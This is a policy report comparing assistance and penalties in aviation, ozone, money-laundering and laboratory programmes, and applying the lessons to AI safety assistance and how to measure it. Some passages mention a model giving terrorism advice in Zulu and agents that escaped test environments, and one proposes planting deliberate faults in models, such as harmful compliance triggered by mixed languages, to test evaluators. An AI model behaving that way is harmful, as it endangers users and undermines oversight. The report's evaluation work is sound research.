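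Pressure amounts to enforcement when it leaves those who refuse to comply worse off than they were before. A hospital that doesn't get a free radiotherapy machine is no worse off than before the offer. An airline that can't open a route to New York because its government employs too few inspectors has lost business, which is a penalty even if no court imposed it. The distinction blurs over time, because a laboratory that has relied on free kits for ten years would experience losing them as a punishment.

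| | Nuclear safety | Cybersecurity | Laboratories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditions on aid | Yes, for radiation sources | None known | Yes, for most molecular measles kits |
| Loss of accreditation | No | No | Yes |
| Peer review | Yes, if the government asks | Partly: researchers rate a country, but agree the rating with its government | Yes, through audits and retesting |
| Publicity | Some | Some, including public accusations under the UN norms | Little |
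| Market access | No, except for countries trying to join the EU | No | No |
| What changed | 48 of 87 countries had the essentials of the first two milestones by 2004 | Average scores rose in Latin America and the Caribbean from 2020 to 2025 | Laboratories that skipped a check for bad samples fell from 10 of 35 to 1 of 98 |
| Strength of the evidence | Moderate: many countries, but no comparison group | Weak: mostly governments' own answers | Strong that the routine changed, weaker on why |

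The laboratories faced the most pressure and have the best evidence of improvement, but this does not show that pressure works, because a test score makes both possible. An organiser needs a score to decide who gets kits, and a researcher needs one to see whether anybody improved. Cybersecurity has no comparable test, so a donor would struggle to set a condition even if it wanted to.

Programmes in aviation, ozone protection and money laundering combined help with much heavier penalties.

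### Aviation: a rating that blocks new routes

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, sets minimum standards for air safety and audits how well each country supervises its airlines. It can publish a bad result but, unlike the United States, it can't close a route. When a foreign airline applies for a permit to fly to the United States, the Department of Transportation asks the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) whether the aviation authority in the airline's home country can supervise it properly. FAA staff normally visit the country and rate it Category 1 or Category 2. Airlines from a Category 2 country can't start new flights to the United States, according to the Flight Safety Foundation's *FAA Downgrades Costa Rica's IASA Rating* (2019).

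The FAA rates the government, but a poor rating hurts the country's airlines, so even a well-run airline has a reason to press its government to hire more inspectors. The FAA also offers help. When it announced Mexico's downgrade, after an assessment that ended in February 2021, it said it was ready to provide expertise and resources (*Federal Aviation Administration Announces Results of Mexico's Safety Assessment*). A downgrade gives a government an urgent reason to accept this help, which it can use to get the downgrade lifted.

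This was Mexico's second downgrade. The FAA had also lowered its rating in 2010 over a shortage of flight inspectors, and promised technical assistance then too, according to *FAA downgrades Mexico safety ratings*. Mexico regained Category 1 within about four months but lost it again just over ten years later. So combining a downgrade with assistance can work quickly without building a lasting ability. By April 2025, Mexico was in Category 1 again, as were Malaysia and Costa Rica, according to the FAA's *International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) Program* (2025).

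The FAA's announcements about Malaysia and Costa Rica don't reveal what had gone wrong in either country. On Malaysia, the FAA (2019) explained that Category 2 meant a deficiency in one or more areas, such as technical expertise, trained staff, record-keeping or inspections. The FAA (2019) had given almost the same explanation for Costa Rica six months earlier. This is a standard definition, and repeating it can make a lack of capacity look like the cause of every downgrade.

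Thailand's downgrade in 2015 had little effect at first because Thai Airways had recently closed its route to Los Angeles, according to Aviation Week's *USA downgrades Thailand's aviation safety to Category 2*. Thailand didn't regain Category 1 until 2025. This delay is consistent with governments acting faster when the penalty does more harm, although Thailand may also have had more to fix. Thailand still faced some pressure, because other countries might have restricted its airlines in response to the rating.

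A penalty can also stay in place for years without solving the problem. Bangladesh and six small Eastern Caribbean states were still in Category 2 in April 2025. They may have lacked the staff to meet the standard, or the islands may have had too few airlines wanting to fly to the United States for the rating to matter much.

No study seems to have separated the effect of the FAA's help from that of its penalty. The closest is *The Economic Impacts of Air Safety Rating Downgrade for Malaysia* (Sarmidi, Khairuddin and Zainuddin, 2021). It compares how an outcome changed for those affected and for others over the same period (a difference-in-differences design), then traces the effects through the industries that buy from airlines or sell to them. This can show how much a downgrade hurts, but not whether Malaysia would have improved as fast with the FAA's help and no downgrade.

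### Ozone: a trade ban and a fund

The Montreal Protocol banned its members from trading ozone-destroying chemicals with countries outside the treaty, unless those countries kept to its limits anyway. The import ban also covered some products containing the chemicals, such as refrigerators. In 1990, the members agreed to create a Multilateral Fund to pay the extra costs developing countries faced in giving up the chemicals. It began with $160 million for three years, plus $80 million to cover India and China, according to the OECD's *Experience with the Use of Trade Measures in the Montreal Protocol* (1997).

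South Korea seems to have joined mainly because of the trade measures. In 1990, it produced 52 percent of the ozone-destroying chemicals it used, up from 36 percent a year earlier, and could probably have become self-sufficient. Early estimates of the cost of adapting were also much higher than the Fund was likely to pay. But South Korea had exported $13.5 billion of electronics in 1989, and the Protocol allowed for a future ban on goods made with the chemicals, even if the goods themselves contained none. South Korea joined in 1992. A year later, the members decided that such a ban wasn't feasible, and it was never imposed.

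India and China faced the same trade measures and made clear that they would join only if they got enough money. *The Multilateral Fund and China's Compliance with the Montreal Protocol* likewise found that access to the Fund was a major reason China ratified. Once these two huge markets had joined, staying out became more costly for everyone else, because there were fewer countries left to trade with. The Fund therefore strengthened the trade ban. The OECD concluded that the Fund's effect on membership could not be separated from the ban's.

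Members that missed their targets mostly got more help. Latvia, Lithuania and Russia had reported their own failures, which governments would be unlikely to do if they expected punishment. In 1997, the other members recommended that funders look favourably on the three countries' requests for money to help them comply. They also imposed a narrow trade restriction. A country still producing a chemical after its deadline could not export recycled supplies of it, partly to stop smugglers from passing off new chemicals as recycled ones.

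Much of the Fund's help went beyond training and paid for investments, such as converting factories to other chemicals. In the earlier example's invented units, it covered part of the 50 that acting on a bad result would cost, as well as the 6 for know-how. The study of China found that funding a whole industry worked far better than funding one project at a time, because it closed major loopholes. If a donor pays one foam factory to switch, another can expand and cancel the gain, but a grant for the whole industry can depend on the industry's total use of the old chemical.

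The most useful attempt to isolate the effect of assistance is Neumayer's comparison of three treaties in *Multilateral environmental agreements, trade and development*. The Montreal Protocol, the CITES convention on endangered species and the Basel Convention on hazardous waste all restrict trade, but only the Montreal Protocol came with generous funding, more than $1.25 billion by about 2002. A 2001 review found only about 20 developing countries actually or potentially in breach of it. CITES and the Basel Convention offered little money and suffered from poor implementation and a lot of illegal trade. Neumayer concluded that the Montreal Protocol succeeded because of its generous assistance.

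The comparison covers only three treaties, so it can't rule out other explanations. As Neumayer acknowledged, a few factories made the ozone-destroying chemicals, whereas millions of people could poach or smuggle wildlife. Industry also found substitutes for the chemicals faster and more cheaply than it had expected, but aid would not produce a cheap substitute for rhino horn.

*Estimating Strategic Models of International Treaty Formation* (Wagner, 2016) models each government's repeated choice of whether to join, and uses ratification dates to estimate how much one country's decision sped up or delayed others'. This is a good way to study how membership spreads, but a country can ratify a treaty long before it cuts its use of a chemical. The Multilateral Fund's *Pioneering environmental change* reports that recipient countries have since completely phased out CFCs, the best-known of these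 chemicals, though the programme was backed by funding and by trade restrictions throughout.

### Money laundering: a public list with a plan attached

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 countries created in 1989, sets standards for preventing money laundering. It evaluates countries and puts those with serious weaknesses on a "grey list". A listed country has promised to fix the problems within an agreed time, according to FATF's *Jurisdictions under Increased Monitoring* (2026). FATF doesn't call for sanctions or extra checks on grey-listed countries, according to U4, an anti-corruption research centre in Norway, but foreign banks may still treat the listing as a warning.

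FATF and its regional partner body draw up an action plan for each listed country. The plan makes help easier to target. If it requires a country to investigate more laundering cases, for instance, a donor knows to train investigators. Being listed gives the finance minister a reason to release the investigators for the course. Many countries leave the list within five years.

*Do Warnings Change Behavior?* (Lagarda and Verastegui, 2026) provides the best recent estimate of the penalty. It compares flows of money just before and just after FATF published its decisions, and separately estimates what each country's flows would have been without the listing. Grey-listing reduced inflows by 1.3 to 2.6 percent of quarterly GDP. Countries recovered only 40 to 70 percent of that loss after complying and leaving the list.

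Julia Morse argued in *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing* (2019) that banks enforce FATF's standards by withdrawing money from countries that FATF lists, and that listing led more states to make terrorist financing a crime. But her estimate of a 14 percent fall in cross-border bank lending rested on only ten countries, and it nearly disappears when the other listed countries are included. The list could still change laws if finance ministers believe it will scare off banks, whether or not it does.

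In *Estimating Money Laundering's Costs*, Nershi (2024) compared countries on an earlier FATF blacklist with weighted mixtures of similar unlisted countries. Blacklisting significantly reduced income per person in some of the blacklisted countries. But banks had no financial losses after news broke that they were involved in a laundering investigation. If markets don't penalise banks for laundering, banks have less reason to stop it on their own. Nershi concluded that political pressure had driven countries to adopt anti-money-laundering laws.

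Fracassi, Lee and Roukny (2025) provide the best evidence that capacity matters. They found that a country's wealth and size were the main factors behind differences in compliance, probably because the system has high fixed costs. A small country needs a financial intelligence unit just as a large one does, but has fewer taxpayers to fund it. The most direct way to separate the two effects would be to compare listed countries that received a lot of help with those that received little, but nobody seems to have done this.

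Leaving the list also doesn't prove that crime has fallen. A preliminary analysis in Insight Threat Intelligence's *Greylisted and Red Flags* found that terrorism was still increasing in listed countries three years later. This gives no sign that the reforms succeeded, though it doesn't show that they failed, because FATF may list countries where terrorism is already getting worse.

### Does the penalty or the help do the work?

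Members of the Montreal Protocol rarely penalised one another, which Chayes and Chayes could cite as evidence for their view. But a credible threat seldom has to be carried out, so Downs and colleagues would also expect few penalties if enforcement were working well. South Korea's decision to join is the clearest example. The IAEA's record fits too, because governments ignored its advice for a decade and made much more progress after it added a condition, although it also improved its help. The FAA and FATF, by contrast, have downgraded or listed many countries. This makes their threats credible, although the threats alone didn't prevent the failures that led to these penalties. Even friendly countries have been listed, including at least eighteen official US allies that have appeared on the FATF's grey list, according to Lawfare.

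On the other view, penalties are mostly irrelevant because the countries that fail would comply if they could. The treatment of Latvia, Lithuania and Russia supports this, as does the poor record of CITES, which had trade restrictions but little money for poorer members. The link between wealth and compliance with FATF's standards also supports it. Fear of the list should affect poor countries at least as much as rich ones, since Lagarda and Verastegui found that the fall in inflows was concentrated in emerging and developing economies.

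The evidence fits a combination of the two views better than either one alone. Pressure was the main reason governments made commitments, and their ability to deliver depended mostly on money and skills. India and China are an important exception, because money persuaded them to commit.

Help and a penalty may also work only in combination, in which case it makes no sense to divide the credit between them. In the earlier example, the ministry loses 55 if it tests its faulty chatbot and postpones the launch without help, and 49 if it does so with help. Suppose that launching a faulty chatbot carries a penalty of 52. The ministry then postpones only if it has help and faces the penalty, because without help it would rather pay 52 than lose 55, and without the penalty it would launch even if it had help.

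### Changes that nobody outside demanded

The United States banned CFCs in most aerosol sprays in 1978, nine years before the Montreal Protocol, and Canada, Sweden and Norway took similar steps. No treaty required this and no foreign donor paid for it. These cases show that governments sometimes act without outside pressure, but they aren't evidence that assistance can get governments to act, because all four countries were rich and had their own scientists.

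Changes that followed assistance alone are harder to find. The five Kenyan laboratories that kept improving after their training programme ended are a good candidate, but they still had accreditation to aim for. Latin American and Caribbean governments reported better arrangements for disclosing software flaws, and no donor is known to have made these a condition of assistance, but hackers had given the governments a strong reason to act. By 1995, according to the OECD, 46 of the 60 developing countries with approved ozone programmes had promised to finish before their 2010 deadline. Nobody required them to finish early, but they could expect the Fund to pay much of the cost.

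Countries that do more than a treaty requires may stop once it becomes expensive. *Trade, Emissions, and Environmental Spillover* found that new regional trade agreements led countries to use more ozone-destroying chemicals relative to their Montreal Protocol targets. Many had been using less than the Protocol allowed, and the agreements narrowed that gap. Where an agreement included provisions on these chemicals, those provisions offset the increase.

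## How far does this record apply to AI?

Most ministries use AI models built by others, just as hospitals in the IAEA's Model Project used radiotherapy machines built by others. Technical assistance could therefore work for AI much as it did for radiation, as long as the danger comes from how people use a model and not from how its developer trained it.

In *AI Safety Governance, the Southeast Asian Way*, Chua, Tham and Okolo (2025) describe Southeast Asian countries as "AI consumers" with little control over how the most capable models develop. They argue that these countries might still contribute a lot to how others deploy and regulate AI.

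Only a few companies build the most capable AI models, so a change in how they test those models would reach ministries all over the world. The Montreal Protocol also benefited from having few producers to influence, because a small number of factories made ozone-destroying chemicals. But AI companies have a strong reason to hurry. Segun, Adams and colleagues (2025), in *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety*, wrote that major technology companies were scaling back internal safety measures to compete for market share, just as governments were becoming interested in safety institutes. A developer that skips a safety check may win customers from a rival, an incentive that measles laboratories don't have. Assistance would therefore probably be less effective with developers than it has been with the laboratories.

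### Testers need permission

A polio laboratory gets its samples from doctors, but an AI tester usually has to ask the company that built a model for access to it. According to a comparison summarised in *From Safety to Innovation* (Iyer, 2024), the first government safety institutes had very little regulatory authority and needed good relations with AI companies to get access to their models. This gives an institute a reason to be lenient with the companies whose models it tests.

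Even the US government relies on voluntary access. In June 2026, President Trump signed an order under which developers can choose to give the government access to some models for up to 30 days before release. The order rules out mandatory licensing and doesn't mention testing, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026). The government's AI standards centre has separate agreements with five developers.

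A testing institute in Kenya has much less to bargain with. It can download an openly available model without permission, but Segun and colleagues point out that African groups have too little computing power to run complex automated tests on frontier models. If the institute received only training, it could end up with skilled staff and very little to test. WHO's networks avoided this problem by sending out kits and reagents as well as teaching people to use them. The equivalent for AI would be computing time and access to models.

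### Tests without an answer key

The samples in a polio panel have known correct results, but no such reference exists for judging whether a request to a chatbot is harmful, and people from the same country can disagree about it.

*SEA-SafeguardBench* (Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models as safety filters, which are meant to detect harmful requests and answers. The test covers English and seven Southeast Asian languages. For one part of it, four people judged each request and answer, and they disagreed more about cultural content than about generic topics. For example, some Thai reviewers might consider criticism of the royal family safe, and others unsafe. The researchers labelled such cases "sensitive", but existing filters can only choose between safe and harmful, so they counted a sensitive request as safe and a sensitive answer as harmful. Both choices are defensible,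 but different ones would have changed the scores.

This limits what AI testers can borrow from laboratories, though much of what a ministry needs to know does have a right answer, such as whether a benefits chatbot gives the correct deadline. The laboratories' record is a better guide to this kind of test than to tests that depend on judging what counts as harm.

Test results also go out of date quickly. Tasawong and colleagues tested two generations of LlamaGuard, Meta's safety filter, and found that the newer one was worse at spotting harmful requests, especially in languages other than English.

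| Type of request | Fall in score in English | Fall in score in Southeast Asian languages |
|---|---|---|
| General | 1.3 points | 5.8 points |
| About local culture, written by native speakers | 2.7 points | 11 points |

The scores are out of 100. If a ministry had tested the older filter and then accepted the upgrade because the upgrade still did well in English, it would have missed most of the damage.

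The Model Project could spend years on a radiation law because the law would stay useful afterwards, but an AI test may be out of date within a year. This is a reason to teach people to write their own tests rather than run long projects that teach a fixed set. It is also a reason to prefer a permanent network to a single course, since WHO's laboratories receive new samples every year and can learn about new requirements at the same time.

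### Skills that could also do harm

Civil nuclear aid may have made weapons programmes more tempting, and some AI safety skills could also help people do harm. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) identifies several ways joint safety work could backfire. Such work could make AI more capable in general, help a rival catch up, expose secrets, or give someone a chance to sabotage shared software. Training models on people's ratings of their answers, a well-known safety technique, also made the models perform better.

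The risk varies a lot between the skills that a trainer might teach.

| Skill | What else it could help someone do |
|---|---|
| Writing and scoring questions in a local language | Very little |
| Reporting incidents | Very little, if the report leaves out flaws that nobody has fixed |
| Writing contracts for AI systems | Very little |
| Running and adapting open models | Build AI products, including some without safeguards |
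| Red-teaming | Get around the safeguards of models that people use |
| Testing for dangerous abilities, such as help with weapons | Learn sensitive information about the weapons themselves |

The first three rows of the table cover most of what a labour ministry needs, so fear of misuse is a poor reason to refuse to train its staff. Teaching the last two skills requires more care about who attends and which results they may take home. The Beijing course for African lecturers taught people to run and train models, which probably adds more to a country's AI capabilities than a course on testing chatbots would.

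Rivals have shared safety technology before. In the early 1960s, the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for devices that prevent the unauthorised detonation of nuclear weapons. Bucknall and colleagues explain that the early devices were simple enough to describe without revealing sensitive information about the weapons. They think the most suitable areas of AI for rivals to cooperate on may be shared protocols and methods for verifying facts about other people's AI systems.

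Sometimes the danger comes from the government that receives the training. Segun and colleagues report that Ugandan police credited facial recognition cameras with helping them arrest more than 836 suspects, while activists worried about the government's human rights record. Teaching the police to find and correct errors in such a system could protect innocent people from arrest, but it could also make the system better at tracking the government's opponents.

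### What recipients want help with

Governments that ask for AI training may not want it mainly for safety. In consultations for the UN's global dialogue on AI, governments ranked capacity building first, while nearly every other group ranked safety first, according to Brookings.

*Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?* (Iluobe and Selvan, 2026) examines 35 speeches and statements by African governments and the African Union, along with the AI strategies of 13 countries. All 13 strategies strongly emphasize economic development. The paper rates attention to safety as high in only two, Morocco's and Nigeria's, and as low in six.

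Ethiopia's strategy received a medium-to-high rating for safety, but its leaders' speeches received a low one. Prime Minister Abiy Ahmed said, "Our slumber worries me more than AI." A safety chapter that leaders rarely mention could be surface adoption, although a speech meant to attract investors would naturally focus on opportunities.

When African governments do discuss risks, they mostly mean disinformation, privacy, biased systems, cybercrime and lost jobs. Segun and colleagues report, for example, that altered audio clips worsened ethnic tensions during Kenya's 2022 election, and that criminals in Ghana use deepfakes to impersonate people's relatives and steal mobile money. Testing a ministry's chatbot before launch would not prevent either problem. Incident reporting would probably help more, because a bank that hears about a new scam can warn its customers.

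Southeast Asian priorities look similar. Chua and colleagues report that close to 70 percent of survey participants wanted governments to prioritize societal risks, such as job losses and misinformation, over catastrophic ones. They had chosen to attend discussions run by AI Safety Asia, so they may not represent the region, but people who attend AI safety events might worry about catastrophe more than most.

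Many African researchers object to importing other people's priorities. Segun and colleagues warn that powerful countries' focus on technical problems could leave out AI's social and economic effects. Iluobe and Selvan cite research by Ireri and colleagues, who found that safety tests designed elsewhere don't transfer reliably to African settings, where infrastructure, languages and state capacity differ. *Building regional capacity for AI safety and security in Africa* (Wiaterek, Abungu and Okolo, 2025) calls for a permanent African task force to reduce the continent's reliance on foreign experts.

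This objection matters for practical as well as moral reasons, because officials are less likely to keep up a practice after the trainer leaves if it addresses somebody else's problem. In 2025, Segun and colleagues reported that only 11 of 41 African countries in a global index showed any activity on AI safety, accuracy or reliability, so in most of them a trainer would have little existing work to build on.

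These researchers also want Africa to pay attention to catastrophic risks. Wiaterek and colleagues say that advanced AI could cause huge devastation, or even human extinction, before it delivers its promised benefits. Iluobe and Selvan criticise African governments for saying little about the concentration of power and the risks of increasingly capable models. Chua and colleagues suggest a regional task force on catastrophic risks, which would leave each government more time for immediate problems.

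One test can sometimes serve both sets of priorities. Wiaterek and colleagues note that GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, gave advice on committing terrorism when asked in Zulu. A ministry that writes Zulu questions to check whether a model makes false claims about benefits could add some dangerous requests with little extra work.

### One set of norms or two?

The United States and China are both recruiting partners for AI initiatives, but neither initiative is mainly about safety. The US-led Pax Silica aims to secure supplies of computer chips, AI and rare earths, and had 24 signatories after its second summit in June 2026. China launched the World AI Cooperation Organization a few weeks later. Brookings reports that participants in a discussion that month thought China had built more capacity abroad by releasing open models than through diplomatic commitments.

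Analysts disagree about how different the 2025 US and Chinese AI action plans are. Just Security, a law and policy site, found growing convergence in three core aspects of policy. In the Atlantic Council's *Reading between the lines of the dueling US and Chinese AI action plans*, an expert describes fundamentally different visions, with the state leading in China and private companies leading in the United States. Both can be right, because governments can agree on what might go wrong with AI and still disagree about who should be in charge of it.

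American and Chinese lists of AI risks seem similar. According to participants in the Brookings discussion, Chinese AI law uses the categories of misuse, malfunction and systemic risk, which also appear in the international safety reports. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance for the Well-being of Humanity* (2025), a Chinese-convened report that a Cambridge researcher co-led, presents American, Singaporean and Chinese frameworks side by side. Standards for AI agents are more likely to diverge, according to the Brookings discussion. If the two countries adopted different tests, an agent could pass one and fail the other, and a ministry using both countries' products would have to choose which result to trust.

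For now, rivalry probably matters more for the conditions donors can set, such as the IAEA's conditions on radiation sources. If an American donor offered computing power only to ministries that test their chatbots, a ministry could ask China for help without that condition. The same could happen if China set the condition and an American donor did not. The two donors could avoid this problem by setting the same condition, but they would have to cooperate.

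Recipients can also benefit from the competition. Chua and colleagues recommend that ASEAN make agreements with the international network of safety institutes, India's institute and China's safety association. Depending on one supplier is risky, as countries in Pax Silica found when the US government delayed the release of Anthropic's Fable 5 model. According to Brookings, many of these countries wanted assurances that they would keep access to American models.

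### The law has arrived

AI safety assistance now operates alongside enforcement, at least for the largest developers. The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...* (2026) describes the European Commission's new powers. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) covers the California and New York laws, and the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) covers the Illinois law.

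| Place | Starting date | Main powers or requirements |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | 2 August 2026, for the Commission's powers | The Commission can evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the market and fine their providers |
| California | January 2026 | Large developers must publish safety frameworks, report serious incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers |
| New York | 1 January 2027 | Developers with over $500 million in annual revenue must publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours |
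| Illinois | Start of 2027 | Similar rules, plus yearly independent audits from 2028 |

The penalties differ widely. New York can fine a developer up to $1 million for a first violation, which a company with $10 billion in annual revenue takes in within an hour. The EU's maximum fine is €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, and 3 percent is about eleven days' revenue. A company might still accept such a fine if a delay would cost it more. Losing access to the European market would be much worse, and the EU's power to block that access makes its law resemble the American aviation ratings.

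Nobody knows yet how firmly the Commission will use its powers. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that it plans to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as December 2026. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents escaped from test environments and hacked other systems.

Some training will now become help with compliance. The large developers can pay for their own training, so the people who check on them need help more. Illinois will need auditors who can judge whether an evaluation was done carefully, and the Commission needs staff who can test a model themselves. California and New York have coordinated on what counts as an AI incident, according to Brookings, so one course could prepare people to handle reports in both states.

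Laws in rich countries that require developers to publish safety frameworks don't oblige a ministry in Accra to test its chatbot, so training there remains voluntary. But these laws could make training more useful in other countries, because an official who has learned to read a developer's framework can use it to ask better questions before signing a contract.

### Which record fits which recipient

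The Model Project is the best guide to helping ministries and other public bodies that deploy AI. These bodies depend on products from abroad, often lack basic skills, and want something that a donor could make conditional on safety, such as computing power. The project's record suggests that help combined with a condition can achieve a lot, but that governments will write policies sooner than they carry out checks.

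Testing institutes are more like WHO's measles and rubella laboratories, which also choose their own methods. Regular checks with feedback should help institutes improve wherever a test has a known answer. The institutes will also need models and computing time, and their work could stall if one donor pays for everything and then stops.

None of the three older programmes is a good model for frontier developers, who already have the skills and stand to lose money by waiting. The closest precedent in those fields is the UN's voluntary cyber norms, which some of the most capable states appear to have broken. The American aviation ratings are a better match because a poor rating threatens business, but Mexico's second downgrade suggests that market pressure may have to continue as long as developers have a reason to skimp on safety.

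## What could be measured to tell whether AI safety assistance works?

The figures that providers publish now are of little use to a donor who wants to know whether ministries respond to help as hospitals did in the Model Project. China has promised 5,000 training places, a Saudi centre taught 6,000 women in a year, and Britain's Inspect software comes with more than 200 ready-made evaluations. These figures count what providers supply, so all of them could double without any more ministries testing their chatbots.

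International comparisons have the same weakness. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (November 2026) rates how ready 24 countries are to manage the risks of advanced AI. It groups 130 yes-or-no facts about each country, collected from public documents, into 22 indicators and grades each indicator from S, the highest, down to D. For capacity building, a country gets an A if it offers training in AI safety or governance at home, supports a programme for other countries, publishes a guide, and provides a tool that others can use. It gets an S if it also keeps some of this up to date. A country could therefore earn the top grade even if its training changed nothing and nobody used its tool.

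A better measure, which the same researchers recommend, is whether people use, maintain and update the tools. Public documents rarely contain this information, which may be why the index doesn't score it.

Another of the 22 indicators comes closer to measuring what authorities do. A country can get an S or an A for controlling how AI is deployed only if its authorities have suspended, withdrawn or restricted an AI product since 2024. About a fifth of the 24 countries got one of these grades. But a single decision is enough, and it needn't have followed a safety test, so a privacy regulator blocking a chatbot for mishandling personal data would probably count.

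The problem extends beyond training. In July, the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) reported that more than 40 types of instrument for governing AI exist, from binding laws to voluntary codes, and that their real-world effectiveness is rarely measured. Some include no metrics, and others measure only inputs. The panel called the evidence on effectiveness "thin" and plans a separate brief on how to evaluate these instruments.

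The lack of evidence isn't limited to AI. The International Growth Centre's *Training for productivity* cites a World Bank review which found that the Bank had invested more than $7.5 billion in civil service capacity building, and notes that there is still little evidence of any effect on what civil servants produce.

### An indicator for each step

Each step of the adoption ladder, from hearing of a practice to keeping to it when it is costly, leaves different evidence behind.

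| Step | What to measure | Source | Cost | How someone could game it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hearing of it | Share of officials who mention testing when a caller asks what they would do before launching a chatbot | Short phone survey | Low | Trainers coach officials on the answer |
| Being able to do it | Share of planted faults that a team finds | Proficiency test | High to set up, then moderate | The agency gives the work to a consultant |
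| Doing it once | A dated test of a real system, which a staff member can rerun in front of a visitor | Test files and a visit | Low | The trainer runs the test, and staff rehearse the rerun |
| Doing it routinely | Share of launches and updates that staff tested beforehand | Purchasing records, matched with test files | Moderate | Staff run trivial tests or leave systems off the list |
| Keeping to it when it is costly | Share of failed tests that led to a delay, restriction or refusal | Dated launch plans, test results and decisions | High, because somebody has to read them | The agency sets the pass mark so low that nothing fails |

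The phone survey should ask an open question, because nearly everyone will say yes if asked whether testing matters, especially people who have just taken a course on it.

To assess routine testing, the evaluator should start from the list of systems an agency bought, not the list of tests it ran. If an agency reports 12 tests but purchasing records show that it launched or updated 40 systems that year, it tested 30 percent of them. The scientific panel also argued that an evaluation should cover the whole deployed system, including its tools and users, and not just the model. A supplier's certificate for the underlying model therefore shouldn't count as a test of an agency's chatbot.

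### Counting costly decisions

The most convincing evidence is that an agency delayed, restricted or refused a system because of a test result. This is hard to fake because the agency has to accept the delay. An evaluator would need dated copies of the launch plan, the failed test result and the later decision to change the plan. The dates matter because government computer projects often run late for other reasons. If the supplier was already a month behind when the system failed its test, the agency could present an ordinary delay as a safety decision.

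The evaluator should divide the number of delays by the number of failed tests, because counting delays alone would reward agencies for buying bad products. An agency that fails ten systems and delays four of them acts on 40 percent of its failed tests. The agency should also tell somebody outside it what the pass mark is before running the test, because otherwise it could lower the mark afterwards.

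This ratio is useful for following one agency over time but not for comparing trained agencies with untrained ones. Untrained agencies seldom test anything, so most have no failed tests to act on. The few that do test are probably unusually careful, and comparing trained agencies only with them would make the training look less effective than it was.

A fairer measure would test the systems that the public ends up using. An independent team could take a random sample of the systems launched by trained and untrained agencies and give them all the same test, with questions that the course never used. Suppose 20 percent of the untrained agencies' systems fail and only 10 percent of the trained agencies' do. That difference would reflect faulty systems that an agency held back. It would also reflect those that the agency quietly got the supplier to fix or never bought, which would not show up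 as delays. The drawback is that the team would need about 200 systems from each group to have a good chance of detecting a fall from 20 to 10 percent.

### A proficiency test for AI evaluators

An organiser could plant faults in models and ask teams of AI evaluators to find them, as a proficiency test like the ones for WHO's laboratories.

The organiser would make ten copies of a small open model and train five to misbehave in specific ways. One might invent a filing deadline whenever the user writes in dialect. Another might reveal a made-up claimant's address if someone asks twice. A third might comply with requests it would normally refuse when they mix two languages. The planted "secrets" would be fictional so that the faults are harmless outside the exercise.

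The other five copies would get the same amount of extra training, but on harmless material. Otherwise, a team could compare each file with the public original, see which had changed, and get full marks without testing anything.

Each team would receive the ten models, labelled A to J, and a list of the kinds of fault to look for, but not the number of faulty models. After two weeks it would report which models were faulty and supply a prompt that triggers each fault. Requiring a prompt makes guessing nearly useless. It also helps the organiser judge unexpected findings. No model is completely free of faults, so a good team may find a real one in a "clean" copy that the organiser didn't know about. The organiser could then try the team's prompt on the original model. If the original misbehaves too, the fault was already there, and the team shouldn't lose marks for reporting it.

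If a team flags four of the five faulty models and one of the five clean ones, its sensitivity (the share of faulty models flagged) and specificity (the share of clean models left alone) are both 80 percent. With only five faulty models, the 95 percent confidence interval for sensitivity, which is roughly the range of true values compatible with the result, runs from about 28 to 99 percent. The team might find nearly every fault, or it might usually miss seven in ten and have been lucky this time.

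Larger panels narrow the range.

| Faulty models in the panel | Faulty models found | 95 percent interval for sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 28 to 99 percent |
| 10 | 8 | 44 to 97 percent |
| 20 | 16 | 56 to 94 percent |
| 50 | 40 | 66 to 90 percent |
| 100 | 80 | 71 to 87 percent |

Specificity needs as many clean models again, so a panel with 20 faulty models should have about 40 in total.

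The right panel size depends on how the organiser will use the score. With five faulty models and a pass mark of four, a mediocre team that finds 60 percent of faults on average will pass about one time in three, and a good team that finds 90 percent will fail about one time in twelve. Those error rates are acceptable if the only consequence is advice and another attempt, but the test would be a poor basis for accreditation or for deciding which institute gets computing time. With 20 faulty models and a pass mark of 16, the mediocre team passes about 5 percent of the time and the good team fails about 4 percent.

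A team could test 40 models in four rounds of ten over a year instead of all at once, provided that its skill doesn't change much between rounds. This would also let the organiser introduce new kinds of fault as models change.

A donor who wants to know how well a course worked can combine results from many teams. Twenty teams with five faulty models each would make 100 attempts in total. But if all the teams get the same five models, every team could fail on the same obscure fault, and the true uncertainty would be larger than the uncertainty in the last row of the table. The organiser should therefore give different teams different faults, which would also make it harder to copy answers.

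A high score shows only that a team can find the kinds of faults the organiser thought of. Faults that arise by accident in ordinary training may be subtler. The organiser could check this by including a few models that users had already found to be faulty.

### Would they have improved anyway?

Even a perfect indicator can't show what caused an improvement. *The Main Barrier to AI Adoption in the Public Sector* (2026) describes two Brazilian government cases in which productivity gains "accompanied" a structured method of AI training. Staff of an internal control office in the Federal District's health department took a course open to any public servant there, and they also used an AI tool built for the office's legal work. "Accompanied" is accurate because the gains could have come from the course, the tool, or the kind of office that signs up for such courses.

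A comparison group helps to separate these explanations. Suppose the share of agencies that test their chatbots before launch rises from 20 to 50 percent after training. Among agencies that didn't take the course, it rises from 15 to 30 percent over the same period, perhaps because newspapers had reported some embarrassing failures. Subtracting the untrained group's 15-point rise from the trained group's 30-point rise gives an estimated effect of 15 points. Economists used this method, called difference-in-differences, to study Malaysia's aviation downgrade.

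The estimate assumes that the trained agencies would also have improved by 15 points without the course. This would be wrong if, for instance, they had signed up because a new minister already wanted more testing. They might then have improved by 25 points anyway, and the course would have added only 5. An evaluator can check whether the two groups moved in parallel in earlier years, though that doesn't guarantee they would have continued to do so.

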